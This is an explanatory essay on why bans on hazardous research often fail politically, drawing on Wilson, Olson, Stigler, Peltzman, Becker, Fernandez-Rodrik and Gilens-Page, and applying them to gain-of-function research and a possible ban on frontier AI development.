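# Why bans on dangerous research and technology fail to pass, and what that implies for restricting AI

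## What does it mean for a ban to have concentrated or diffuse costs?

A ban is a binding government rule that forbids a line of research or a technology because of the harm it may do, while ordinary regulation allows the activity and sets terms for it. Many proposed bans fail, including some that their supporters believe would do much more good than harm. Political scientists and economists usually begin their explanation with how many people a ban would help, how many it would hurt, and how much each person has at stake.

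One example is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The dispute concerns experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. After COVID-19 spread across the world in 2020, some scientists and officials attributed it to a laboratory in Wuhan, China, while others held that the virus came from animals. Few people outside virology defended the experiments, yet they went on for years. The United States government issued an executive order on the subject and later adopted a general policy against funding such work. The policy is dated July 20, 2026, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

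### The cost of the ban and the cost of the hazard

In this debate, "costs" can mean the cost of the hazard, which is the harm or risk of harm that an activity imposes while it continues, or the cost of the ban, which is what people lose when the activity stops. Either cost is concentrated if it falls on a few people or organisations that each have a large stake, and diffuse if it is spread over many people whose individual stakes are small or uncertain.

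Even the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose classification most writers on the subject use, mixed the costs a policy imposes with the problems it might reduce. Gustavsson (1980) reports in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson's 1973 examples of widely distributed costs included both general tax burdens and rising crime rates.

The risks of gain-of-function research and the costs of banning it fall on very different people. An escaped pathogen could reach anybody, so the hazard is diffuse. Everyone runs a small risk of unknown size, and nobody can name the victims in advance. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, makes the same observation about gun violence, whose future victims cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are. The costs of a ban are concentrated on the virologists who must stop their experiments and the laboratories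 where they work, while most people would not notice any cost.

In practice, a ban can have both concentrated and diffuse costs. Under the 2026 policy, according to Mondaq, institutions that take federal money must check all their life-sciences research against the new criteria and train their researchers every year. Institutions across much of American biology therefore have to do the paperwork, while only a few laboratories lose experiments.

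A ban's benefit is the removal of a hazard, so "research with diffuse costs" and "a ban with diffuse benefits" describe the same situation. The stock phrase in economics, "concentrated benefits and dispersed costs", describes the opposite situation, such as a tariff that pays a few producers a great deal and charges each shopper a little. Giberson (2010) traces the idea to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of American tariffs, and credits Mancur Olson's later book on group size and collective action with bringing it to most economists. A ban on a hazardous activity has concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. The textbook *No Free Lunch* argues that the people who would bear the costs of such a policy have every reason to inform themselves and resist, so society tends to get too few of these policies.

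In a hypothetical example from OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, a rule against air pollution would cost ten large companies $8 million each ($80 million in all) and be worth an average of $10 to each of 340 million Americans ($3.4 billion in all). The benefits are more than forty times the costs. But each company has 800,000 times as much at stake as the average citizen, and according to the textbook, the companies are likely to lobby much harder.

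The example assumes that the rule is beneficial, and the puzzle depends on that kind of assumption. If a ban would do more harm than good, its failure needs no special explanation. If the cleaner air were worth 20 cents a person instead of $10, the total benefit would be $68 million, less than the $80 million cost, so the rule would leave the country worse off. The ten companies would fight it just as hard, because each would still lose $8 million. Fierce opposition from a few losers is therefore poor evidence that a ban is either good or bad.

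People dispute whether particular bans meet the condition. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the American policy. The work he has in mind includes experiments in which the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu virus and, as he describes it, made a new human pathogen. Defenders of such experiments answer that they help the world anticipate pandemics and prepare vaccines. The disagreement over AI is even wider, because people disagree about both how likely a catastrophe is and how much good the technology would do.

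### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Wilson set out his classification in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973) and developed it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He was replying to the political scientist Theodore Lowi, who had sorted policies by the kind of coercion they involve. Wilson thought Lowi's categories were too hard to tell apart, so he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on few people or on many. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* points out that the classification depends on how people perceive those costs and benefits. In the table below, "costs" means the costs of the policy, which may be a ban. The examples come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*.

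| | Costs fall on few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to few** | *Interest-group politics*: workplace safety rules, with unions on one side and employers on the other | *Client politics*: price supports for American sugar growers, which every buyer of sugar pays for |
| **Benefits spread over many** | *Entrepreneurial politics*: closing tax loopholes, as Congress did in 1986 | *Majoritarian politics*: the creation of Social Security, the American public pension, in 1935 |

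Client politics is quiet because the beneficiaries want to avoid attention, which might lead the people who bear the costs to organise. When both sides have a large stake, they bargain. Gustavsson reports Wilson's view that the result resembles a contract that each side keeps trying to renegotiate, often with help from allies and the courts. Majoritarian questions are left to parties, elections and open debate, since no organised group has much reason to take them up.

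Such a policy is called "entrepreneurial" because nobody in a large public has enough at stake to organise the rest, so a policy entrepreneur must take up the cause and bear the cost. The usual example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), drawing on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, describes how Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer and left journalists and rival candidates to publicise the labels. He did not try to organise consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. Once he had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing so again was often enough. Such campaigns tend to single out a villain, and Wilson thought they left little room for compromise, because a softened bill loses its moral appeal.

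A ban on gain-of-function research belongs in the entrepreneurial cell, with its cost on a few laboratories and its benefit spread over everyone.

Sources disagree about how much that placement predicts. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* argues that a programme usually cannot pass when only its opponents have organised. Melnick gives a contrary example. American environmental law put heavy costs on a fairly small number of companies to give everyone cleaner air and water, and Congress passed it, then tightened it. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, a teaching note on health policy, takes a middle position. It says that the typology cannot predict outcomes and that entrepreneurial victories are occasional and short-lived, often following a catastrophe. That reading seems the most defensible. Supporters of a ban in this cell will probably need an entrepreneur and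 some alarming event, but the placement doesn't determine whether they will win. In the gain-of-function case, a pandemic was such an event, at least for those who blamed a laboratory, and a general policy still took until 2026.

Two objections to the scheme bear directly on bans. The first, from Gustavsson, is that Wilson never says what costs and benefits should be measured against. His example is a Swedish proposal to cut the marginal tax rate in one income bracket from 65 to 60 per cent. Compared with existing law, the cut favours a few people at the expense of the many, but compared with a world without progressive income tax, those few still pay extra. The same problem arises with a rule that ends research grants. If the baseline is that laboratories receive grants, the rule takes something from a few of them. If the baseline is no grants, the laboratories had been receiving a benefit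 at the taxpayer's expense, which is client politics, and the rule stops it. Politicians who want to end a grant have an obvious reason to prefer the second description.

The other objection, from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, is that the spread of costs is itself a product of politics, because lawmakers can write a bill so that more or fewer people bear its costs, depending on who they expect to oppose it. The chapter therefore sorts policies by whether supporters and opponents have organised, rather than by how costs are spread. This makes the scheme more accurate at the time of a vote, but it leaves out why some groups organise and others do not. Wilson's version is more useful for thinking about a ban that nobody has yet drafted.

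### Where a ban on AI would fall

A ban on AI development is much harder to classify. Frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, comes from a small number of developers who spend enormous sums on it. A ban would impose highly concentrated costs on them, which should make the politics entrepreneurial, as with gain-of-function research. But it would also impose diffuse costs on the people and businesses in nearly every line of work who use these models.

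That second group is large because AI has the traits of a general-purpose technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the three usual ones: many parts of the economy use the technology, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam engines, electricity and semiconductors are standard examples. A technique for making a flu virus more transmissible has none of these traits to a comparable degree.

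Each mark of a general-purpose technology adds a different kind of loser from a ban. Because AI is widely used, a ban that covered existing models would take a working tool away from people who have it. Because it keeps improving, even a ban on only new models would deprive users of better versions. Because it prompts other inventions, a ban would also hurt the customers, patients and companies that those inventions would have reached. These losers cannot yet identify themselves, and some do not yet exist. They are as scattered as the future victims of a pandemic, and a politician who listened only to organised groups would hear little from either.

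Some users have much more at stake than others. Someone who drafts letters with a chatbot has a diffuse stake, but a software company that has built its product on another firm's model may have enough at stake to hire lobbyists. So may a chip maker that sells to the developers. "Concentrated" and "diffuse" are two ends of a scale, and many organisations that depend on a general-purpose technology fall somewhere between them.

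So the politics of an AI ban depends on which part of the dispute you look at. It is entrepreneurial between developers and a public that fears a catastrophe, and majoritarian between the many who would enjoy cheaper services and the many who would be safer. If an organised occupation wanted a ban to protect its members' jobs, its dispute with developers would be ordinary interest-group politics.

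A restriction on AI could even produce client politics if it took the form of a licence that existing developers held and newcomers could not get. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry and fares in American air travel from 1938, worked this way for the airlines for decades. The same chapter acknowledges that trade policy can fit several categories at once, so AI is not the only issue that is hard to classify.

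Nobody knows how large the various costs would be. In *Models of Regulation*, DeLong (1982) relays a question the legal scholar Peter Schuck raised about Wilson's typology: what happens in the common case where no one can tell how costs and benefits will fall? For AI, this is close to the whole problem. A worker may expect to gain from the technology and also lose a job to it, and a company may not know whether it will end up buying from the developers or being harmed by them. People in that position may stay out of the fight, or follow whoever convinces them where their interest lies. Wilson allows for this by emphasizing perceived costs, but that makes a ban's place in his typology depend on persuasion.

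### Four kinds of ban

A "restriction" is any binding limit on an activity, from a cap, licence or pause to a full ban. Bans also differ in what they forbid, and different kinds of ban provoke different opponents.

Under a funding ban, a government will not pay for an activity, but others may still do it with their own money. The American policy of 2026 is mainly a funding ban, although some accounts suggest something broader. Wain-Hobson calls the listed research prohibited, and the headline of *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives a similar impression. Mondaq states more exactly that the policy prohibits federal funding and also requires institutions that take federal money to monitor certain research funded by other sources.

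Grant holders and their universities are the natural opponents of a funding ban. They may be careful about how loudly they object, because they depend on the same government for much of their other work. Violations of the 2026 policy can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for funding. A ban on government funding for frontier AI would achieve little, because private companies pay for most of its development.

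A ban on conduct forbids an activity no matter who funds it. It draws opposition from groups that a funding ban doesn't affect, such as private laboratories, companies and their investors, and enforcing it takes inspectors and penalties that reach people who have never applied for a grant. A rule against training AI models above a certain size would be a ban on conduct, and it would affect developers immediately and their suppliers soon after.

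A ban on sale still allows people to make or study a thing, but not to sell it. Sellers oppose such a ban, and so do customers, who notice when a product is withdrawn but not when an experiment is never run. The ban would also leave some of the hazard in place. A developer forbidden to sell a model could still build it and use it internally, and a pathogen could still escape from a laboratory that was studying it.

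A temporary moratorium forbids an activity for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Opponents lose only time, so they should resist it less than a permanent ban. But a delay may do nearly as much harm as a ban to a company that has borrowed money to build data centres and not finished them, or to a doctoral student in the middle of an experiment. Opponents also have reason to suspect that a pause will be renewed. Supporters face a different problem when the moratorium expires. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* advises opponents of any measure that follows a public shock to delay it, because the measure becomes less likely to pass as attention fades. A moratorium adopted after an accident is likely to expire when few people are still thinking about the accident, and its supporters must then win the argument again, against the same few organisations that had most to lose at the start.

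## How can a few defenders defeat a ban that would help many more people?

Suppose a government is considering a ban that would be worth $1 billion a year to its 330 million citizens, or about $3 each. The ban would cost each of the five firms that carry on the activity $100 million a year, for a total of $500 million, half of what the citizens would gain. Suppose also that everyone knows and agrees on what the ban is worth, so that the case for it is as easy to make as it could be. The economist Mancur Olson gave the usual explanation of why such a ban might still fail.

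### Olson's condition

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people who share an interest won't necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and want the same thing. Many social scientists had assumed they would. They may not act because they want a collective good, a benefit that the group cannot withhold from any of its members. If a ban passes, a citizen who gave nothing to the campaign is as safe as one who gave a week's wages. Leaving others to pay for such a benefit is called free-riding.

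Olson stated the condition for acting alone with a little algebra. Let V be the value of the collective good to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and C the cost of obtaining the good. The member gets F × V, and so has a reason to pay the entire cost alone if

F × V > C.

Now suppose that a campaign large enough to settle the outcome would cost either side $10 million.

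| | Citizens | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Members (equal stakes) | 330 million | 5 |
| V, the group's stake | $1 billion | $500 million |
| F, one member's fraction | 1/330,000,000 | 1/5 |
| F × V, one member's stake | about $3 | $100 million |
| C, the cost of a campaign | $10 million | $10 million |
| Does one member have reason to pay it all? | No | Yes |

The citizens' total stake is a hundred times the cost of the campaign, and the firms' is only fifty times. If each group decided as a single person would, the citizens would be more willing to pay for the campaign. But no individual citizen will spend $10 million to gain $3, while any one firm would spend $10 million to save $100 million.

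Few people can fund a whole campaign, but the same reasoning applies to small gifts. A citizen who gives $1 breaks even only if the gift raises the ban's chance of passing by 33 percentage points, while a firm that gives $1 million breaks even if its gift lowers that chance by one point.

Even the firms will spend less on lobbying than would be best for them as a group. Each firm gets a fifth of whatever its lobbying saves the industry, so it stops when another dollar would save the five firms less than $5 in total. A single owner of all five would keep going until another dollar saved less than $1. A citizen who gets an equal share of a ban's benefits, split among 330 million people, would stop when another dollar would bring the public less than $330 million in total.

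Olson also noticed what he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Suppose a campaign cost $60 million, and one firm had $300 million at stake while four others had $50 million each. The largest firm would have reason to pay for the whole campaign, and the others could free-ride. Olson thought that groups with such unequal members were more likely to act than groups of equals. An industry with one dominant firm may therefore defend itself more reliably than one with five equal firms, each hoping another will pay.

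### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member has reason to pay the whole cost alone, as each of the five firms does when the campaign costs $10 million. If the campaign cost $150 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but they could each pay $30 million and still come out well ahead. They would then be an "intermediate" group, which may or may not reach an agreement. They have a fair chance of reaching one because five firms can easily see which of them has not paid.

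The citizens are a "latent" group, in which nobody notices whether any one member contributes, so nobody has a reason to respond. They also have to do organising work that the firms mostly avoid. Before the campaign has achieved anything, someone has to find the members, get them to agree on who pays what, and hire a staff. Economists call the resulting disadvantage of large groups the group-size paradox. How far it explains why politics serves some interests better than others is still debated, and much of the review essay *Olson's Logic of Collective Action*, written fifty years after the book, is about this question.

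Olson's evidence came partly from the size of business lobbies. He cited the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who counted 421 trade associations in the metal products industry. Of these, 153 had fewer than 20 members, and the median had between 24 and 50. More recent figures also show a large business presence. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a directory of Washington lobbies for 2006 listed 13,776 organised interests, about 52 per cent of them corporations, trade associations or professional associations. Public-interest groups made up 4 per cent. Counts of lobbying groups are weaker evidence of influence than a record of which groups win.

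Olson thought that a single industry is usually a small group, but that business as a whole is a latent group, with the same difficulty organising as consumers or taxpayers. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for American industry, got about half its money from some 5 per cent of its members and often failed to stop measures it opposed. So a ban that hurts five firms badly will meet organised resistance, but a ban that costs every business a little may not, unless some of those businesses have much more at stake than the rest.

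Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson argues that they do so through "selective incentives", which reward members who contribute or punish those who don't. A union can require workers to join. Other organisations sell their members something useful and spend part of the proceeds on politics. Econlib, an online economics library, says that in Olson's view their lobbying is a by-product. His best example is the American Farm Bureau Federation, which grew out of county associations that governments had encouraged and farmers joined for technical advice. Later it drew members through insurance and other businesses. Its membership sometimes grew fastest when its political positions were least popular, which suggests that many farmers were joining for the services.

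In the example, a group campaigning for the ban would therefore need to offer something besides the ban. This is harder for people who want protection from a remote hazard than for farmers, who already share business needs.

### What politicians do with the pressure

Olson's argument is mainly about who organises. Several economists at the University of Chicago went on to ask what governments do in response.

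George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" described regulation as a product. According to a retrospective by Carrigan and Coglianese, he claimed that firms can acquire regulation from government as they might acquire anything else in a market, and that they use it to serve their own interests and keep out competitors. Stigler thought regulation usually came about this way.

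No firm will pay for a ban on its own business, so on Stigler's account the five firms should try to defeat the ban. They might also try to replace it with a rule they prefer. Suppose the government offers a licence instead, with safety requirements that cost each firm $20 million a year. If those requirements keep out a newcomer that would have taken $30 million a year from each firm, the firms are better off with the licence than with no rule. They may then sincerely support safety regulation while still fighting the ban. A company might also pay for a ban if it applied to somebody else's product.

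Rules can have this effect even when they also protect the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The United States requires manufacturers to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, imposed costs that led many smaller banks to leave the business.

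Stigler's claim goes too far as a general law. A critique in ProMarket, which the Stigler Center at Chicago publishes, puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, considered the economists' approach the most promising theory of how industries capture regulation, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research meant to support it. If industries wrote nearly all the rules that govern them, it would be hard to explain why any government ever imposed a costly ban on an organised industry.

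Peltzman's model allows for such cases because the losers also have some influence. Stigler had already argued that a winning coalition can be too large, since the gain per person becomes too small to be worth much. *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) formalised the idea and showed that the costs of using politics limit the winners' gains as well as their numbers. The more a policy takes from the losers, the more they oppose it, and the more the winners must spend on quieting them.

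A politician in this position has a reason not to give either side everything it wants. Citizens who would never donate to a campaign can still vote, and voting takes very little effort. Olson thought that people ignore burdens below some threshold, which would explain why many vote for a party they would never give money to. The politician therefore weighs the firms' money against the votes of people worried about the hazard, and looks for a policy that loses as little of either as possible.

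Peltzman's approach therefore suggests that a proposed ban will often end as a partial restriction. Suppose a full ban would deliver $1 billion in benefits and cost the firms $500 million, while stopping only the most dangerous half of the activity would deliver $800 million and cost them $150 million. By choosing the partial restriction, the politician can satisfy most of the worried voters and give the firms much less reason to fight. Extending the restriction to a full ban would add $200 million in benefits and $350 million in costs. In this example, the partial restriction is also better for the country than a full ban, although a politician might choose it only for the votes.

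Diminishing returns to group size also affect the ban's supporters. Few people would change their vote over a benefit of $3 each. But suppose part of the hazard falls on 50,000 people who live near the firms' plants, and the ban is worth $2,000 a year to each of them. Together they would receive $100 million of the total annual benefit, and each would have enough at stake that they might turn up at a meeting. A campaign could do better by organising them than by appealing to the whole country.

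But voters can only punish a politician for a decision they know about and can connect with a result. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* calls this traceability. If a committee stops the bill, the firms will know within the hour, but if an accident happens eight years later, few voters will remember which committee it was.

Gary Becker's 1983 model of competition between pressure groups (reviewed in den Hertog's *General Theories of Regulation*, 1998) gives more reason to hope that beneficial bans will pass. Becker emphasized waste, the amount by which the losers' losses from a policy exceed the winners' gains. In the example, leaving the activity alone costs the citizens $1 billion a year and is worth $500 million to the firms, so the waste is $500 million a year. The greater the waste, the more the losers stand to gain from change relative to what the winners stand to lose. Other things being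 equal, wasteful policies should therefore meet more pressure and survive less often.

A ban should therefore be more likely to pass if it does more good on balance. If the hazard cost the citizens $5 billion a year instead of $1 billion, they would push harder for the ban, while the firms would have no more to lose. Becker also pointed out that every group has some free-riding, so a group's success depends on how well it controls free-riding compared with its opponents.

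That last condition is doubtful when one side is 330 million people. If the ban is worth $5 billion, the average citizen's stake rises from $3 to $15, still too little to make anyone fund a campaign. Becker's result is most persuasive when both sides already have organisations that can turn a larger stake into more pressure. If the citizens have none, making the ban five times as valuable may hardly change the pressure they exert.

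### Defenders need to win only once

Supporters of a ban also have to win at every veto point, a stage at which somebody can stop a proposal, while opponents need to win at only one. Suppose that the ban must get through a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers, then obtain a president's signature and survive a court challenge. If it has a 70 per cent chance at each of these six points, its chance of surviving all of them is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent.

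The calculation assumes that the six results are independent, which they seldom are. The same party may control both chambers and the presidency, and a frightening accident would help the ban at every stage. In the extreme case, a ban that passes the first stage is certain to pass the others, so its overall chance is 70 per cent. The true figure for a popular ban could be far above 12 per cent, so the calculation mainly illustrates why extra stages help people who want to keep things as they are.

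Many stages also let the defenders choose where to fight, and they may need only one friendly committee chair. If the five firms put all their effort into one committee and cut the ban's chance of passing there from 70 per cent to 20 per cent, its overall chance falls from 12 per cent to about 3 per cent. To get back to 12 per cent, the supporters would have to raise its chance at each of the other five stages from 70 per cent to 90 per cent.

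Supporters can try again. If a ban had an independent 12 per cent chance of passing each year, it would have about a 71 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten years. But somebody has to keep the campaign going that long, and Olson's argument gives reasons to expect that the firms will be better at this, because they have the same $100 million at stake every time the bill comes back.

Once a ban has passed, the veto points make it harder to repeal, because a repeal must get through them too. The public may also stop arguing about it. According to Gustavsson, Wilson observed that people soon take most new government powers for granted. An order from a president or a government department can avoid several of the veto points, but a later president or department can usually reverse it just as easily.

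### Voters who do not know whether they will lose

A beneficial ban can also fail without any lobbying. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed how a majority could vote down a beneficial reform even when voters are rational and don't mind taking risks. They studied the removal of trade barriers, but argued that the same logic applies to any reform whose gains and losses are partly uncertain.

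Take 100 voters. Forty know that they will gain 0.2 each from the ban, in whatever units measure their income. Among the remaining 60, 20 will gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2, but none of the 60 knows which group they will be in. With one chance in three of gaining and two in three of losing, each of them expects

(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) = −0.067.

All 60 vote no, and the ban fails by 60 votes to 40. If it had passed, 60 people would have gained and 40 would have lost, for a total gain of 12 and a total loss of 8. If everyone had known beforehand whether they would gain or lose, the ban would have passed by 60 to 40.

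In the original model, the uncertainty comes from the cost of changing jobs, because workers must pay for training before they learn whether they will do well in the expanding industry. After a ban, a firm might similarly have to invest in a substitute before it knew whether it could make the substitute at a profit.

Uncertainty can also cause people to accept a change that most of them will regret. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 10 voters in 100 are certain to gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but nobody knows who will be in which group. The average for those 90 is a gain of about 0.015, so everybody votes yes, and 70 people then discover they are worse off.

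If people adopt a bad reform, they find out how it affects them and a majority can repeal it, but if they reject a good one, they learn nothing new and have no reason to vote differently the next time. The prospect of repeal makes matters worse, because some voters will refuse to adapt to a change they expect to be temporary. The result is a bias towards the status quo that doesn't depend on anybody's influence.

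The winners could promise to compensate the losers, but Fernandez and Rodrik argue that the promise may not be believable. In the main example, the winners gain 12 and could pay the losers 8, leaving 4. After the vote, however, the 60 winners are a majority and have an incentive to stop paying.

They cited Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s as evidence. Authoritarian governments opened these economies to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. The model fits that history, but so does the simpler explanation that the firms ruined by free trade no longer existed to oppose it. A 2004 comment in the same journal, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, argues that a reform encourages people to move into activities that benefit from it, and that these people will then vote to keep it. This could happen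 even if they would have rejected the reform with full knowledge beforehand. A ban might gain defenders in the same way, as firms build their businesses around the substitute.

The argument does not apply to every ban. In the example of the five firms, each citizen expects to gain $3, so a simple vote would pass the ban overwhelmingly, and only lobbying or a veto point could stop it. The argument also does not fit gain-of-function research very well, since the virologists who would lose their experiments know who they are. It fits a ban on something that many people use in their work, such as a common pesticide, when each farmer is unsure whether the alternative will work on his own land. Even then, uncertainty is not sufficient, because enough farmers must expect to lose on average even though the country as a whole would gain.

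### What the theory leaves out

Olson's condition is strongest when people care about their own money. His argument that it also holds for unselfish people is unconvincing. He claimed that a rational altruist would not make a contribution too small for anyone to notice. But suppose a $100 donation raises the ban's chance of passing by one in a million. The donor's own expected gain is a tiny fraction of a cent. The ban's net benefit to everyone, after subtracting the firms' losses, is $500 million a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth $500 a year. Someone who cares about strangers as much as about themselves therefore has a good reason to give the $100, even if nobody will notice its effect.

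Olson did allow for moral motives in another way, by counting guilt at not helping and pride in helping as selective incentives. He declined to use them in his explanations, partly because a theory is very hard to test if it can explain anyone's behavior by their conscience. He also conceded that his theory was not sufficient for philanthropic and religious lobbies. Campaigns for bans are often much more like these lobbies than like trade associations, so his theory may not be sufficient for them either.

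Groups that already exist for another purpose are a further exception, because they don't have to organise from scratch. The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned against alcohol in the United States, drew its main support from Protestant churches, whose members were already meeting every week. Olson thought that federations of small local groups had a similar advantage, since members who know one another can put pressure on those who don't help. Defenders of an activity can use existing organisations too. A scientific society that runs journals and conferences already has members, staff and an address list when someone proposes to ban its members' experiments.

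The theory also has trouble with stakes that are hard to express in money. Olson suggested in a note that people who expect an infinite or incalculable benefit, as believers in a utopia might, could rationally contribute even in a very large group. The same might hold for people who believe that a technology threatens everyone's life. But suppose someone thinks a ban would remove a 1 per cent chance of their own death, and values their life at $10 million. Their stake is $100,000. If their $100 donation again changes the ban's chance by one in a million, the expected benefit to them is ten cents. Fear for one's own life therefore overcomes the free-rider problem only if the stake is practically unlimited or the donor also cares about other people.

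Defenders can have such stakes as well. The National Rifle Association combines gun manufacturers, who have a commercial interest, with a mass membership of gun owners whose attachment to their guns is not mainly financial. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* reports that about 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stronger background checks at gun shows, and that Congress repeatedly voted them down. If we counted only the firms that would lose money, we would greatly underestimate this opposition.

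Finally, the models mostly take people's opinions as given. Wilson thought the most important new policies follow a change in opinion, which organised groups can rarely bring about alone. According to Gustavsson, Wilson attributed such changes to dramatic events, unusual leadership, new political elites and the gradual spread of ideas through the media. His example was American car safety legislation in the 1960s, which Congress passed over the objections of well-organised business groups, including manufacturers with a great deal of money at stake.

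## Does organised opposition actually decide which policies pass?

The car safety law passed despite rich and well-organised opponents, but one case cannot show how often that happens. To find out, political scientists have collected large numbers of proposals, recorded who wanted each one, and checked which became policy.

### The rich, the middle class and the lobbies

The best-known test is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). It uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, Gilens estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups and checked whether the change happened within four years.

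The preferences of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted government policy when considered separately. Gilens and Page then put all three into one statistical model, in which each group's coefficient measures how strongly its support raised a proposal's chances. The coefficient for middle-income citizens fell to 0.03, while those for affluent citizens and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Several news outlets took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy, a conclusion Gilens and Page had not drawn.

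Their critics point out that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 89.6 per cent of them. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The rich did better at getting new policies adopted, as proposals that only they favoured passed 37 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for those that only the middle class favoured.

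When two groups' preferences are so similar, it is hard to tell statistically which group the government is following. Bashir (2015) tested this with artificial data in which he set the influence of the middle class at about half that of the affluent. In more than a fifth of his trials, Gilens and Page's method still showed the middle class having essentially no influence. Gilens disputed the criticism. Bashir also noted that the original model explains less than 10 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what decides whether a proposal passes.

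The similarity persists even on questions where the groups seem to differ. Enns gives a hypothetical example in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), in which 72 per cent of the middle class and 60 per cent of the rich want more school funding, while 52 and 40 per cent want a higher minimum wage. The groups are 12 points apart on each question, but both rank school funding first, so a politician who listened only to the rich would still choose what the middle class preferred. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. According to Enns in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), that figure comes from 5.1 per cent of the data, and equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes in over two decades.

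Gilens's second test, limited to proposals on which support among rich and poor differed by more than ten points, suggested that the wishes of the poor made no difference. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, attributes this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each of two sets of data disappears when the sets are combined. Greater support from the poor went with a greater chance of passing, both among proposals that the rich liked more than the poor did and among those that the poor liked more. But the proposals that the rich preferred passed more often overall and tended to have little support among the poor, so support from the poor seemed not to matter once the two sets were combined.

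To check this, Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence. Gilens's method gave typical estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data. This similarity doesn't show that influence is equal, because Enns found in further simulations that a corrected method would credit both groups with influence even if the government had listened to only one.

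The argument about income is only partly relevant to the politics of bans. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Such families are not the few organised defenders in Olson's theory. Interest groups come closer, and the evidence on them is more helpful. When Enns dropped the income groups and compared the public as a whole with the interest groups, both predicted policy about equally well. His coefficients imply that, with public opinion at the middle of its scale, a proposal has about a 13 per cent chance of passing if the groups are as opposed as possible and about a 68 per cent chance if they are as supportive as possible. With the groups at the middle of their scale, moving the public from most opposed to most supportive raises the chance from about 11 to about 71 per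 cent.

Those are correlations, and few proposals are near the extremes. They are also based only on questions that a polling company thought worth asking, which leaves out the obscure provisions where lobbying probably matters most. Still, they suggest that organised groups influence which policies pass but don't fully decide it.

The 185 disagreements also show how hard it is to change policy. In 125 of them the proposal did not pass, so the side that preferred existing policy won about two-thirds of the time. Failed proposals accounted for 58 of the rich's 98 wins and 67 of the middle class's 87.

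### What happened in 98 lobbying fights

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki and colleagues took a random sample of Washington lobbyists from official disclosure reports and asked each one about the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, many of which never reached the newspapers. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified the sides on each issue, and followed what happened under Presidents Clinton and Bush.

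Policy had not changed on about 70 per cent of the issues after two years and about 60 per cent after four. When it did change, it usually changed substantially. The sides' resources, such as lobbying budgets, campaign donations and staff, explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

Baumgartner and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that lobbyists work in coalitions, and a rich company often finds itself on the same side as a poor charity, so the two sides of an issue are more evenly funded than individual lobbies are. The second is that existing policy already reflects the influence of whoever was powerful in the past. A wealthy industry that has mostly got what it wanted has little to ask for, and its lobbyists spend much of their time protecting what it has.

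Lobbying money can affect which bills pass even though spending is only weakly linked to results. Suppose an industry ignores bills that have a 10 per cent chance of passing, and spends $10 million against each bill that has a 60 per cent chance, cutting that chance to 40 per cent. It will lose on 40 per cent of the bills it opposes and only 10 per cent of those it ignores. Comparing spending with results would make lobbying seem to backfire, although each campaign cut the bill's chance of passing by a third.

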